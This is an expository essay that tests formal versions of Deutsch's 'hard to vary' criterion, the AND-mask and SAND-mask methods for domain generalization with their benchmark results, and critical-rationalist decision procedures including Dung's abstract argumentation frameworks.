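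This defence requires adding background knowledge to the formula, because Acc(E) is the probability of the data given E alone. But for someone whose background knowledge includes Greek religion, "Demeter grieves yearly" predicts winter in three words. To exclude that, we have to admit only good explanations as background knowledge. We then need to know some good explanations before we can use the formula, which was supposed to tell us which explanations are good.

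### A score for ad hoc additions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a measure for a single addition to a theory, based on a test by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Let E be the theory, B the background knowledge and H a hypothesis that someone adds to deal with an awkward observation. H is ad hoc if it makes the observation more probable and if E and B make H less probable than it was. Its degree of ad hocness is

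P(H) − P(H | E, B)

The measure gives a sensible answer for Vulcan, the planet that astronomers proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Suppose an astronomer first gave Vulcan a probability of 0.3, then lowered it to 0.03 after decades of failed searches. Adding Vulcan to Newton's mechanics is then ad hoc to degree 0.27.

This measure gives the wrong answer for the repaired myth. Let E be the claim that Demeter in her grief drives the warmth away from Greece, and H the claim that the warmth she drives away goes south. Suppose a Greek gives E a probability of 0.8 and, if E is true, gives H a probability of 0.25. H cannot be true unless E is, so its probability before we assume E is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The degree of ad hocness of H is then 0.2 − 0.25, or −0.05. By this measure the repair fits the myth better than an unrelated claim would. The same happens with every addition that can be true only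 if the theory is, and people usually make additions of that kind to save a theory.

Because the measure is a difference, it can't exceed P(H). If someone explains Mercury's orbit by an invisible demon, with a probability of 0.001 initially and 0 given everything we know, the degree of ad hocness is only 0.001. Vulcan comes out 270 times as ad hoc as the demon. Dividing the probabilities instead of subtracting them would correct this, but it wouldn't change the verdict on the myth. Both versions also need P(H), the probability of the addition before we take account of the theory or any background knowledge, which is hard to estimate for a planet.

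### Fitting weather that never happened

The formula for hv holds the data fixed and changes the explanation. To capture Deutsch's complaint that the myth could be adapted to anything, we have to change the data and see how much of the explanation must change too. Elton suggests measuring this by the length of the shortest program that turns the existing model into one that reproduces the new data. Like other forms of Kolmogorov complexity, this length is uncomputable, so Elton proposes approximating it by searching for the smallest change to the model that reproduces the new data within a chosen margin of error.

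Someone also has to choose the new data. Elton points out that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out random data, and suggests using only data that physical processes generate. But this changes what the measure rewards. Such data can reveal that a theory needs little change to fit what the world goes on to do, which is the merit Deutsch calls reach, but not that it needs little change to fit things that never happen, which is the flaw in the Persephone myth.

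For the fault we need imaginary data. There are four possible combinations of January weather in Greece and Australia, and we can ask which small change, if any, would fit each theory to each combination:

| Greece, Australia | Persephone myth | Axis tilt |
|---|---|---|
| cold, cold | no change | no small change works |
| cold, warm | the warmth goes south | no change |
| warm, cold | Persephone visits in July and the warmth goes south | the axis leans the other way |
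| warm, warm | Persephone visits in July | no small change works |

The myth and its near variants fit all four combinations, and the tilt theory and its near variants fit two. On Balduzzi's measure of falsifiability, which is 0 for a theory that can fit everything, the myth and its variants score 0, and the tilt theory and its variants score 0.5. This is promising because it reproduces Deutsch's judgement without needing a measure of how long the explanations are.

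The difference shrinks, however, as we add places. With five places in each hemisphere, the tilt theory and its variant score 0.75 and the four versions of the myth score 0.63. With five hundred in each, the scores are 0.97 and 0.96. The myth keeps a score near 0 only if its believers may make a separate exception for every town, and Deutsch argues that nothing in the myth prevents this. But a list of allowed edits that includes "except in Oslo" would let us attach the same exception to the tilt theory. Geometry rules it out there, together with our knowledge that sunlight behaves the same way in Oslo as elsewhere. A procedure would therefore need a rule for deciding which exceptions each theory permits, and for now the person using it has to decide.

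### Counting variants by meaning

The problems with synonyms arise because the formula compares texts. An obvious repair is to compare their meanings instead, so that replacing "tilted" with "slanted" doesn't produce a different explanation but replacing "Demeter" with "Artemis" does. We could then forbid ties without disqualifying every explanation.

The easiest way to decide whether two texts state the same explanation is to check whether they make the same predictions. Under this rule, replacing "tilted" with "slanted" rightly doesn't create a new explanation. But replacing one goddess with another in the myth doesn't either, and the tilt theory becomes the same explanation as the bare statement that the seasons alternate. We need a finer distinction, based on what each theory claims to exist.

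A formal language does not by itself determine which variants of an explanation are really different. If the name "Demeter" occurs only in the myth, replacing it throughout with "Artemis" is like replacing one letter with another in an equation. The swap is a real change only if we know something about Demeter and Artemis apart from the story, such as which of them is Persephone's mother. The words in the tilt theory of the seasons are not interchangeable because other theories connect them to many other things. Replacing "Sun" with "Moon" contradicts what we know about which of them warms the ground.

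To compare explanations by meaning, we need to translate each one into a common language, and we need a large body of accepted knowledge in that language to fix what the words refer to. This is close to Deutsch's requirement that an explanation should fit with other good explanations, and it may well be the right way to understand the criterion. Nobody has written down such a body of knowledge even for the seasons, let alone for all of science.

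### The share of variants that still work

Another repair is to ask what share of an explanation's variants work as well as it does, instead of the yes-or-no question of whether it stands on a peak. The smaller the share, the harder the explanation is to vary. Elton links this to the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a death, and the models that fit equally well form the Rashomon set. The size of this set would measure internal variability, but Elton knows of no easy way to calculate it for a neural network.

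The share also depends on which variants we include. Elton argues more generally that enough additions and subtractions can turn any explanation into any other, so all explanations are equally variable unless we restrict the class of variants. If the variants of the myth are the stories in which one of the twelve Olympian gods causes winter, every one of them works and the share is 100%. If we add a thousand mortals who can't command the weather, the share drops to about 1%, and the same myth now counts as hard to vary.

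When a theory has numerical parameters, Bayesians already calculate the share of parameter values that still fit the data. They call this share the Occam factor, and they count a small one against the theory. The adjusted Newtonian theory of Mercury's orbit had an Occam factor of about 1/35, so it would do well if a small share meant a good explanation. General relativity has nothing to adjust, so its only version fits and its share is 100%.

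The conflict disappears once we separate Elton's two kinds of variability. Given Mercury's actual orbit, we can hardly change the adjusted number, but if the orbit had been different, another number would have fitted it just as well. The Occam factor and Deutsch's third mark both penalise a theory for the second fact, while the share of working variants counts the first in its favour. Anyone who uses the share to measure hardness to vary must therefore exclude numbers tuned to fit the data. To give relativity a meaningful share, we would also need a list of altered versions of the theory and a way of weighting them, which is as hard to supply as a prior over all theories.

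*Review Beginning Of Infinity 3* (2012), a blog post about Deutsch's book, suggests looking at how sharply an explanation gets worse when it is changed. It is hard to vary if any small change makes it much worse, and easy to vary if small changes make it only slightly worse. This improves on the local-maximum test because it counts the swap of goddesses against the myth, which is no worse after the swap.

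Steepness is easy to calculate for a numerical parameter. Suppose we have measured the height of the noon Sun in Athens at midsummer and at midwinter, each with a standard error of half a degree. Changing the tilt by one degree moves both predictions by two standard errors, which makes the pair of measurements about 55 times less probable. With eight measurements, the factor would be about nine million. Steepness therefore grows with the amount of data, whether the theory is good or bad. The adjusted Newtonian theory also has a steep peak, and careful enough measurements would make it as steep as we like.

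### Parts that do explanatory work

The remaining repair is to check whether each part of the explanation helps to explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this in their rubric, which gives its highest grade for checking that every part is "essential and load-bearing". If each part only had to help predict the data, a computer could do the checking by removing or replacing each one and recalculating the probability of the data. But "because" would fail that test, and so would the Earth's axis and the Sun if the explanation included the formula for the temperatures.

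*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, an online essay, argues that there is no procedure for deciding whether a detail is essential or decorative. It concludes that "hard to vary" comes down to "I can't see how to change it without breaking it", which describes the person judging more than the explanation. A reader's comment below the blog post on peaks makes the related objection that we can tell whether an explanation still works after a change only if we already know what it is supposed to do. The criterion therefore seems to presuppose what it was meant to define.

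In some theories, mathematics supplies the missing standard. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons, has eight gluons, the particles that carry the force. If we remove one, the equations give some events negative probabilities and others probabilities above one. A computer could check this without a definition of explanation. The theory has consistent variants, but none is close to it. Those with 3 or 15 gluons need quarks with two or four kinds of charge instead of three, which experiments rule out.

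The myth of the seasons has no such internal check. Replacing the grieving Demeter with Artemis causes no mathematical error, so we have to judge for ourselves whether she would serve equally well. Others can test that judgement, because anyone who thinks an explanation is easy to vary can write down the variant and let them see whether it accounts for the same facts. Nobody can show in the same way that an explanation is hard to vary, since that would require checking every variant, including those no one has thought of.

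## Learning only what holds in every setting

Nobody can check every variant of an explanation, but we can often check whether an explanation that works in one setting also works in another. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) turns this check into a training rule for neural networks, taking the phrase "hard to vary" from Deutsch. The rule is meant to find patterns shared by several environments, the settings in which people collected the data.

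"Learning explanations that are hard to vary" gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions marked in red arrows and the other with them written in by hand. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the notes, but this won't help with an unmarked third book. A student who had only the first book would never have learned to use the notes, but could have learned to play chess from either one.

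A neural network's output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how far the output is from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss changes as each weight increases (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

When training data comes from several environments, the usual practice is to average their gradients. The average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, so a pattern that helps in only one environment still changes the weights. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR. A geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, acts like a logical AND. The geometric mean of 1 and 0 is 0, so a pattern has to help in every environment to have any effect. Training is somewhat slower with the geometric mean, because averaging reduces the overall loss faster.

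### A score for consistency

Their formal version of "hard to vary" starts from the weights θ* at which training stops. We choose an environment e and a small tolerance ε, and gather every setting of the weights that we can reach from θ* by gradual changes without altering the loss in e by more than ε. Judged by e alone, these variants are as good as the original. We then calculate their loss in another environment e′. The inconsistency of θ* is

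I(θ*) = largest value of |L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ)|

over all pairs of environments and all the variants θ. L_e is the loss in environment e. The invariant learning consistency of a training method is minus its average inconsistency over random starting weights, so higher is better.

Suppose a network has to fit a curve that rises in two steps, with the left half of the curve in one environment and the right half in another. A small network can fit both halves by using one unit for each step. Changing the second unit's weight from 1 to −0.5 barely affects the fit on the left half but ruins it on the right, so this patchwork solution has high inconsistency.

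Searching all the variants is impractical for a large network, so Parascandolo and colleagues derive a training rule from a simplified case. They assume the loss is bowl-shaped around the solution and each weight affects it separately. The inconsistency is then ε times the largest ratio between the bowl's steepness in one environment and its steepness in another. Their rule follows the geometric mean of the gradients, which slows learning in the directions where the environments disagree.

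### The AND-mask by hand

The geometric mean is undefined when gradients have different signs, and a single zero stops all learning for that weight. The practical rule, called the AND-mask, therefore uses the ordinary average but applies it only where enough signs agree. With d environments and a threshold τ between 0 and 1, it updates a weight only if

|positive gradients − negative gradients| ≥ τ × d

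where the left side counts environments. Otherwise the weight gets no update from that step's gradients.

Suppose a network is learning to recognise cows in photographs from three farms. One weight responds to the animal's shape and the other to grass. Cows at farms A and B stand on grass, and those at farm C mostly stand on sand:

| | Shape weight | Grass weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at farm A | −0.2 | −0.9 |
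| Gradient at farm B | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Gradient at farm C | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Average | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Difference between sign counts | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary step (half the average, reversed) | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Step with the AND-mask, τ = 1 | +0.1 | 0 |

Ordinary training moves the grass weight twice as far as the shape weight, although this makes the network worse at farm C. With τ = 1 the difference has to be 3, so only the shape weight moves. With τ at 1/3 or below, both weights pass and the rule is the same as ordinary training.

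Parascandolo and colleagues use a similar example to compare the AND-mask with invariant risk minimisation, a 2019 method that looks for features on which one classifier is best in every environment. If grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one set of images and 90% in another, invariant risk minimisation can learn to ignore it because the percentages differ. The AND-mask can learn this from the first set alone if we treat each image as its own environment, since a fifth of the cows in that set have no grass behind them. But if some images labelled "cow" contain no cow, the AND-mask may discard the features of cows too.

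### The experiments of 2020

The main test was an artificial task with a built-in shortcut. Each example had 34 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. Two of the numbers gave a point on one of two intertwined spirals, and the spiral determined the class. The other 32 numbers were the shortcut. They formed a fixed pattern for one class and its negative for the other, with a different pattern in each of 32 environments. In the test data the shortcut numbers were random, so only a network that had learned the spirals could do better than chance.

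A single linear rule can use the shortcut in all 32 training environments, because it has 32 weights to satisfy 32 conditions. The network can learn this rule quickly, and the rule has small weights and perfect accuracy on the training data. It would be simpler than the spirals by almost any measure. The AND-mask rejects the rule, even though it works in every training environment, because the environments pull its weights in different directions.

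The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Standard networks did no better than chance, with or without the usual techniques against overfitting, and neither did a method that hides from the network which environment an example comes from. A standard network needed 1,024 environments before it used the spirals instead of the shortcut.

Two further experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network can memorise the training images even when their labels are random. Treating each image as an environment and slightly raising the threshold prevented this, while a network trained on the correct labels still learned to classify new images. When 25% of the labels were random, the ordinary network memorised them, and its accuracy on new images peaked and then fell. The network with the mask mostly ignored the wrong labels and kept improving.

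The best threshold in the experiment with 25% random labels was 0.2. In a batch of 80 images, this requires only 48 (60%) to agree, which is closer to a majority vote than to a logical AND. About 9% of the weights would pass even if every sign were random.

The last experiment used CoinRun, a computer game in which a character collects coins and avoids enemies. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained a strong player by reinforcement learning, then trained a second network to copy its choices in 1,000 situations from each of 64 levels. On 2,000 new levels, the ten best networks trained with the mask copied the player more closely than the ten best without it. Each method had 1,024 tuning trials, so the comparison was fair, but it tested imitation rather than learning to play.

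### Where the mask gets stuck

If a weight's gradients have random signs in 16 environments, the probability that all 16 agree is 1 in 32,768. Parascandolo and colleagues count this as a strength, and prove that the mask suppresses random patterns exponentially fast as the number of environments grows, while averaging suppresses them only in proportion to that number. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) warn that the mask also creates large "dead zones", where the gradients disagree and the weights receive no update.

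In tests on the spirals, the mask depended heavily on momentum, the share of earlier steps that most training methods add to each new one. Momentum carries the weights across dead zones. Performance also depended on the random starting weights, since some networks start in a dead zone. Adding noise to the data made performance worse.

The sensitivity to noise arises because the mask ignores the size of the gradients. If the grass gradient at farm C were −0.01, all three signs would agree and the grass weight would move even further than under ordinary training in the table. If noise changed it to +0.01, the weight would not move at all. The SAND-mask (a smoothed AND-mask) replaces this all-or-nothing decision by multiplying each update by

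max(0, tanh((agreement − τ) / σ²))

Here agreement is the absolute value of the gradients' average sign, between 0 and 1, and σ² is the variance of the gradients divided by the square of their mean. The function tanh rises smoothly towards 1. With τ = 0.8 and a gradient of −0.01 at farm C, the shape weight gets 83% of its usual step and the grass weight gets 39%.

Shahtalebi and colleagues compared the methods on the spirals, with 16 environments, and on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. They tuned each method in two ways, using data from the training environments or from the test environments. Only the first is possible when the new environment is really unknown. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

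| Method | Spirals, tuned on training environments | Spirals, tuned on test environments | DomainBed, tuned on training environments | DomainBed, tuned on test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.8 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 54.7 | 89.0 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 | 64.6 | 67.2 |

Shahtalebi and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed version lost most of the original's advantage on the spirals. On Colored MNIST, a DomainBed dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, it beat the AND-mask by 62.3% to 58.6% when tuned on the test environments. They present this as a large improvement, but invariant risk minimisation scored 67.7%. They also note that a mask cannot end training, so the network keeps changing as long as some loss remains, even if this makes it worse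 in new environments.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed collection and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods for coping with new environments.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task they picked out the features that influence the outcome. For diabetes these included education and past smoking, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate in new environments than models restricted to causes. On the eight tasks with enough data, they also tried the AND-mask and four other methods motivated by causality, and none improved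 on ordinary models trained on a broader list of possible causes.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that in three of these tasks many of the supposed causes had an unstable relation to the outcome, while many other features had a stable one. In their own simulation, a model using all the features did better when the non-causal relations stayed the same in the test data, and a model using only the cause did better when those relations reversed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks cannot reveal the benefit of ignoring misleading relations because they contain no harmful change in those relations. Average scores can also hide such changes. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures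 from Spurious Correlations* identifies groups of test cases, sometimes more than half of them, on which models that do better on familiar data do worse.

These are good reasons not to read the benchmarks as refuting the idea, but two other findings count against the methods themselves. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that with few training environments, the pressure to find shared features can make a network discard information it needs. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the methods' failures to hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome and differ between environments. In their example, an outcome rises with a feature inside every environment but falls with it in the pooled data. Invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training both learned the wrong trend, while a model given summary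 statistics for each environment learned the right one.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound. They call the gains marginal, which is fair for judging sentiment (66.6% for the best method against 65.6% for ordinary training) but not for diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). No method was best on every task, and one that did well on kitchen videos came last on motor faults. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that on Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by 72% to 69% with 500 training examples, but only by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

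*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models when a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. Several sets of features may be invariant, and the examples can help choose between them. With n examples, no method can reliably pick the better of two candidates if their errors in the new environment differ by less than roughly 1/n. Knowledge of invariance helps most when the change between environments is large, because large changes produce large differences in error.

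All these benchmarks measure accuracy, which Deutsch's criterion is not about. A network trained for invariance can be less accurate than an ordinarily trained one because it ignores a symptom that helps prediction but explains nothing. The benchmarks therefore show that invariance is an unreliable way to improve predictions, but not whether it is a mark of a good explanation.

### Invariant, but not an explanation

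The method captures one part of what Deutsch wants, that a good explanation doesn't change from place to place. If the environments are Greece and Australia, the Persephone myth's rule that January is cold produces gradients of opposite sign in the two, so the mask blocks it. A rule based on the height of the Sun produces gradients of the same sign in both.

This version of the criterion drops the requirement that every detail play a role. The inconsistency score penalises only changes that are harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Replacing Demeter with Artemis is harmless everywhere, so the score does not penalise it, even though Deutsch objected to the myth because such substitutions are harmless. The mask likewise does not remove unused parts of a network. A weight that affects nothing has a gradient of zero in every environment, so the mask leaves it at its random starting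 value. Parascandolo and colleagues got their most robust results by adding a standard penalty on large weights, a separate simplicity rule that shrinks the unused ones.

The score can also count against a good explanation. Near the equator, temperatures hardly change during the year, so changing the angle in the tilt theory by several degrees wouldn't spoil its predictions there, though it would in Athens. The theory therefore has a high inconsistency if one of the environments is equatorial, even though the angle is essential to it. The edit-based score for hard-to-vary explanations pools all the data, so it doesn't have this problem.

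Conversely, a pattern can be the same everywhere and explain nothing. Machlanski and colleagues mention predicting an illness from its symptoms, which may work equally well in every hospital although the symptoms do not cause the illness. Similarly, in Athens, Oslo and Sydney, a stick casts its longest noon shadows in the cold months. A network trained on shadow lengths would get gradients of the same sign in all three cities, and the mask would let it learn the rule. But the low Sun causes both the long shadows and the cold, and a longer stick would lengthen the shadow without changing the temperature. Data from a city with a longer stick would show that the rule fails, but someone has to think of collecting them.

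## Deciding by criticism without scores

Someone who thinks of trying a longer stick can drop the shadow rule at once, without calculating anything. Several of Popper's followers think every choice between explanations should work like this. In their view, we keep the explanation that has no unanswered criticism, and we don't need to score it.

The philosopher David Miller, once Popper's research assistant, argues in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) that reason neither demands nor forbids adopting an idea. It only forbids keeping an idea that does not withstand serious criticism. His *Machine Guessing* adds that experience cannot supply the ideas, because every event belongs to countless types. If a walker eats a red mushroom at dusk and falls ill, the experience doesn't show whether to avoid red mushrooms, all mushrooms or eating at dusk. The walker has to guess, and later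 experience can only rule the guess out.

To turn criticism into a decision procedure, we need rules for when a criticism succeeds and for what to do if several explanations survive or none does.

### Problematic and refuted theories

Deutsch calls a theory problematic when someone finds an apparent flaw in it. It counts as refuted only if it is a bad explanation and someone has a good explanation of the same things, or of more. One mark of a bad explanation is that it fails to account for what it is meant to explain. By this rule, Mercury's orbit made Newton's mechanics problematic but did not refute it. General relativity refuted it by explaining that orbit as well as everything Newton's theory had explained. The bare denial of a theory, such as "gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime", can't refute it because the denial explains nothing.

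Deutsch's rule fits this history better than Popper's view that one accepted counterexample is enough. It also helps when we don't know which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, physicists could logically have given up any of countless assumptions, but they found only one good explanation, a badly attached optical cable.

The rule can refute a theory that has never made a false prediction. Suppose one theory is that a die can land on any face, and its rival is that a hidden weight makes it land on six every time. If the first roll is a three, it contradicts the weight theory. If the first twenty rolls are all sixes, they contradict neither theory, but only the weight theory explains why the other faces never appear. The any-face theory is then refuted, and calling the sixes a coincidence would not save it, because coincidence could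 explain any result.

Likelihood cannot be applied to this case until someone adds probabilities to the any-face theory. If all faces are equally probable, three sixes in a row favour the weight theory by 216 to one. Deutsch's rules give no such figure and include no threshold for how many sixes make a regularity. People who disagree about that can roll the die again, which will usually settle the matter, though sometimes only after many rolls.

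Deutsch also defines expectation without probability. We expect a result under a theory if any other result would make the theory problematic. For example, suppose a cook measures out pieces of dough with ordinary kitchen equipment, and a laboratory balance later shows that they weigh exactly the same. This is unexpected because our explanation of how kitchen equipment works implies that it isn't that accurate, so the equality needs its own explanation.

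Deutsch treats "better" as only a partial ordering, because two theories may explain overlapping sets of facts or have different faults. "Better" also does not mean "truer", since a good explanation can contain fewer truths than a bad one.

### Doing without credences

Many philosophers hold that a rational person must have a degree of belief, or credence, in every proposition, and that credences must obey the laws of probability. One argument for this uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who is 90% confident that it will rain tomorrow, and also 90% confident that it won't, should be willing to pay 90 cents for each of two bets that return a dollar if they win. That person pays $1.80 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

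Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, replies that such arguments work only on people who have already agreed to put a number on each belief. Cox's theorem, often cited as a proof that beliefs must follow the laws of probability, starts from three assumptions:

- A single real number measures each belief.
- The belief in "not P" depends only on the belief in P.
- The belief in "P and Q" depends only on the belief in Q and the belief in P given Q.

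Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who uses Bayesian methods at work, rejects the first as a general rule because it implies that any two propositions are comparable. We would always have to believe one more than the other, or both equally. Deutsch's partial ordering does not assume this.

Masrani is wrong that the Dutch book argument rests on Cox's theorem. It is a separate argument about betting, but the reply works against both. Someone who has no price for a bet can decline it, and if they decline both bets on the rain, they lose nothing.

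But sometimes we have to act. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land. The president will alert the army and not the banana plantations, and Alexander argues that this implies the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, answers that the president need only think of some options and criticise them, and that alerting the plantations fails because it would accomplish nothing. This doesn't settle the argument, because "it would accomplish nothing" is a claim about what the aliens will probably do, and a Bayesian would ask how confident the president is in it.

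A better objection is that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" put probabilities on unprecedented political events and did much better than chance. Masrani points out that they rarely used Bayes' theorem and succeeded by looking for mistakes in their own forecasts. He may well be right about how they arrived at their numbers, but the numbers were still informative. Their record shows that credences are useful when someone has made many forecasts and others have checked them, though few explanations come with a record like that.

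The procedure that Masrani recommends in place of credences has four steps:

1. Think of possible actions and of arguments that each will turn out well.
2. Criticise each one as severely as possible, and ask other people to do the same.
3. Repeat both steps in proportion to the importance of the decision.
4. Choose the one that best survives, and if there is more than one, keep going.

The first step matters because it allows new options, whereas an expected-value calculation compares only the options already on the list. When a friend was deciding whether to quit a job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking leave.

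### Criticisms that settle something

Choosing the theory that "best survives" criticism may still involve a hidden score. Temple tries to remove it in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* by admitting only decisive criticisms. An argument is decisive if we can't accept it and reject its conclusion without contradicting ourselves. If a theory of the seasons implies that Australia is cold in January, the criticism that Australia is warm then is decisive, because anyone who accepts it has to give up the theory. Saying that the tilt theory is elegant is not decisive, because an elegant theory can be false.

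Elliot Temple, who calls this approach Critical Fallibilism, adds that ideas succeed or fail only at a purpose. A fast-food burger, for example, succeeds as lunch but fails as a gluten-free lunch. Likelihood could not exclude the almanac of January weather, but this approach can reject it as an explanation of the seasons while accepting it as a guide to packing a suitcase.

We can make an indecisive argument decisive by stating the purpose more exactly. "This restaurant is close" doesn't rule out going somewhere else. But if the purpose is to eat within five minutes' walk, "that one is further than five minutes away" rules a restaurant out. Temple conjectures that every sound argument can take this form. But someone has to choose the five-minute limit, and a restaurant six minutes away fails as completely as one in another city. For explanations, someone has to choose how large a misfit counts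 as failure, which is the kind of question that significance thresholds were meant to answer.

### Keeping track of attacks

As criticisms accumulate, some of them answer others, and a computer can keep track of them. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) represents a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It makes no further use of the arguments' content. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of accepted arguments if that set attacks each of its attackers. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable relative to it.

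We can compute it with a short loop, which *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) also gives:

1. Accept every argument that has no remaining attackers.
2. Remove the arguments just accepted and everything they attack.
3. Repeat until there is nothing new to accept.

Here is a debate about the seasons with five arguments:

| Name | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
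| Myth | Demeter's grief makes the whole world cold in January. | Tilt |
| Tilt | The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. | Myth |
| Sailors | Sailors found Australia warm in January, so the myth is false. | Myth |
| Doubt | Sailors tell tall stories, so their report proves nothing. | Sailors |
| Logbooks | These sailors' logs have proved accurate about other ports. | Doubt |

Myth and Tilt attack each other because they are rivals. In the first round only Logbooks has no attackers, so the loop accepts it and removes Doubt. Sailors now has no attackers, so the second round accepts it and removes Myth. Tilt then has no attackers, so the third round accepts it. The grounded extension is Logbooks, Sailors and Tilt.

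If nobody had checked the logbooks, the first round would accept Doubt and remove Sailors. Myth and Tilt would then attack each other with nothing to break the tie, so the loop would stop without accepting either. Dung has a similar example about Richard Nixon, who as a Quaker should be a pacifist and as a Republican should not. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. The online post *my experience with my debate policy* argues that when two people each think the other is wrong, the matter is inconclusive until one can point to an asymmetry. The sailors' report provides one here.

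This is a decision procedure. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) proves that the grounded extension always exists and is unique. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, note that with n arguments the process settles after at most n steps. No two accepted arguments attack each other, which helps with a difficulty that Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, raises about Popper's philosophy. Scientists always face unsolved contradictions, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Dung's method records a contradiction as an attack and draws no conclusions from the conflicting arguments together.

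The loop departs from Deutsch's rule in one respect. If we delete Tilt from the table, the loop still removes Myth in the second round, although no rival is left to replace it. Deutsch would call the myth problematic but not refuted. We can restore this distinction by adding a step after the loop ends, in which a removed explanation counts as refuted only if the loop has accepted a rival that accounts for everything the removed one accounts for. This requires a list of what each explanation accounts for, but the comparison is then mechanical.

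### Who decides that a criticism counts

Suppose a believer adds the repaired myth, in which Demeter sends the warmth south. It attacks Tilt and Myth, and they attack it, but the sailors' report doesn't. The loop accepts Logbooks and Sailors, removes Doubt and Myth, and then stops, because Tilt and the repaired myth attack each other. To break the tie, we have to add Deutsch's objection that the warmth could as easily have gone anywhere else. The believer may answer that being easy to vary is no fault in a true story. If we add that answer and nothing attacks it, the tie returns.

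So we can't use the loop to decide anything until someone has decided what belongs on the list. Temple's test helps somewhat, because a computer can check whether two statements in a formal language contradict each other. The sailors' report passes the test, but the complaint about the warmth does not, because an explanation can be both easy to vary and true. The complaint becomes decisive only if we make "find an explanation that is hard to vary" the purpose. That moves the judgement from the criticism to the statement of the purpose, and we then need a way to tell whether an explanation is hard to vary.

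Deutsch accepts that people may disagree in good faith about what counts as a problem, or even as an explanation. Darwin's theory, for example, explained species in a new way that did not involve predicting future ones. Such disagreement would undermine a method meant to give theories authority, because two scientists might draw opposite conclusions from the same result. It does not undermine a method meant only to expose errors, because the two scientists will pursue different research, and one may find something that both regard as a problem. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it implies that the method is not a decision procedure.

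Deutsch does forbid one way of manipulating the list. A defender can't simply declare a flaw harmless, because that claim needs a supporting theory, which is also open to criticism. In the table, Doubt therefore has to be a separate argument, which Logbooks can then defeat.

Some criticisms also require very little agreement. Miller points out that a critic may assume the theory under attack. For example, the myth implies that January is cold in Australia. We can compare that with the weather, and the believer cannot object that we assumed the myth. An argument that assumes a theory in order to support it, however, is circular.

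### Criticisms of criticisms

A commenter on Temple's post objects that to know a criticism is decisive, we'd have to know that no one could ever answer it, which is as hard as proving a theory true. Temple replies that "decisive" describes the logical relation between an argument and its conclusion, not how certain the argument is. If we need four bedrooms and a house has three, that rules the house out, although we may have miscounted. The commenter responds that if a later argument can override a decisive one, it must carry more weight, so we are still weighing arguments.

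Dung's method shows that this does not follow. It uses no weights, and Logbooks overrides Doubt because no criticism on the list answers Logbooks. But any new criticism, however feeble, can change the verdict. For example, adding "The logbooks may be forgeries" would bring back Doubt and undo the case against the myth until someone replied. Masrani accepts that criticism can go on without end and limits it by the importance of the decision. This is sensible, but the choice of when to stop can then determine the result.

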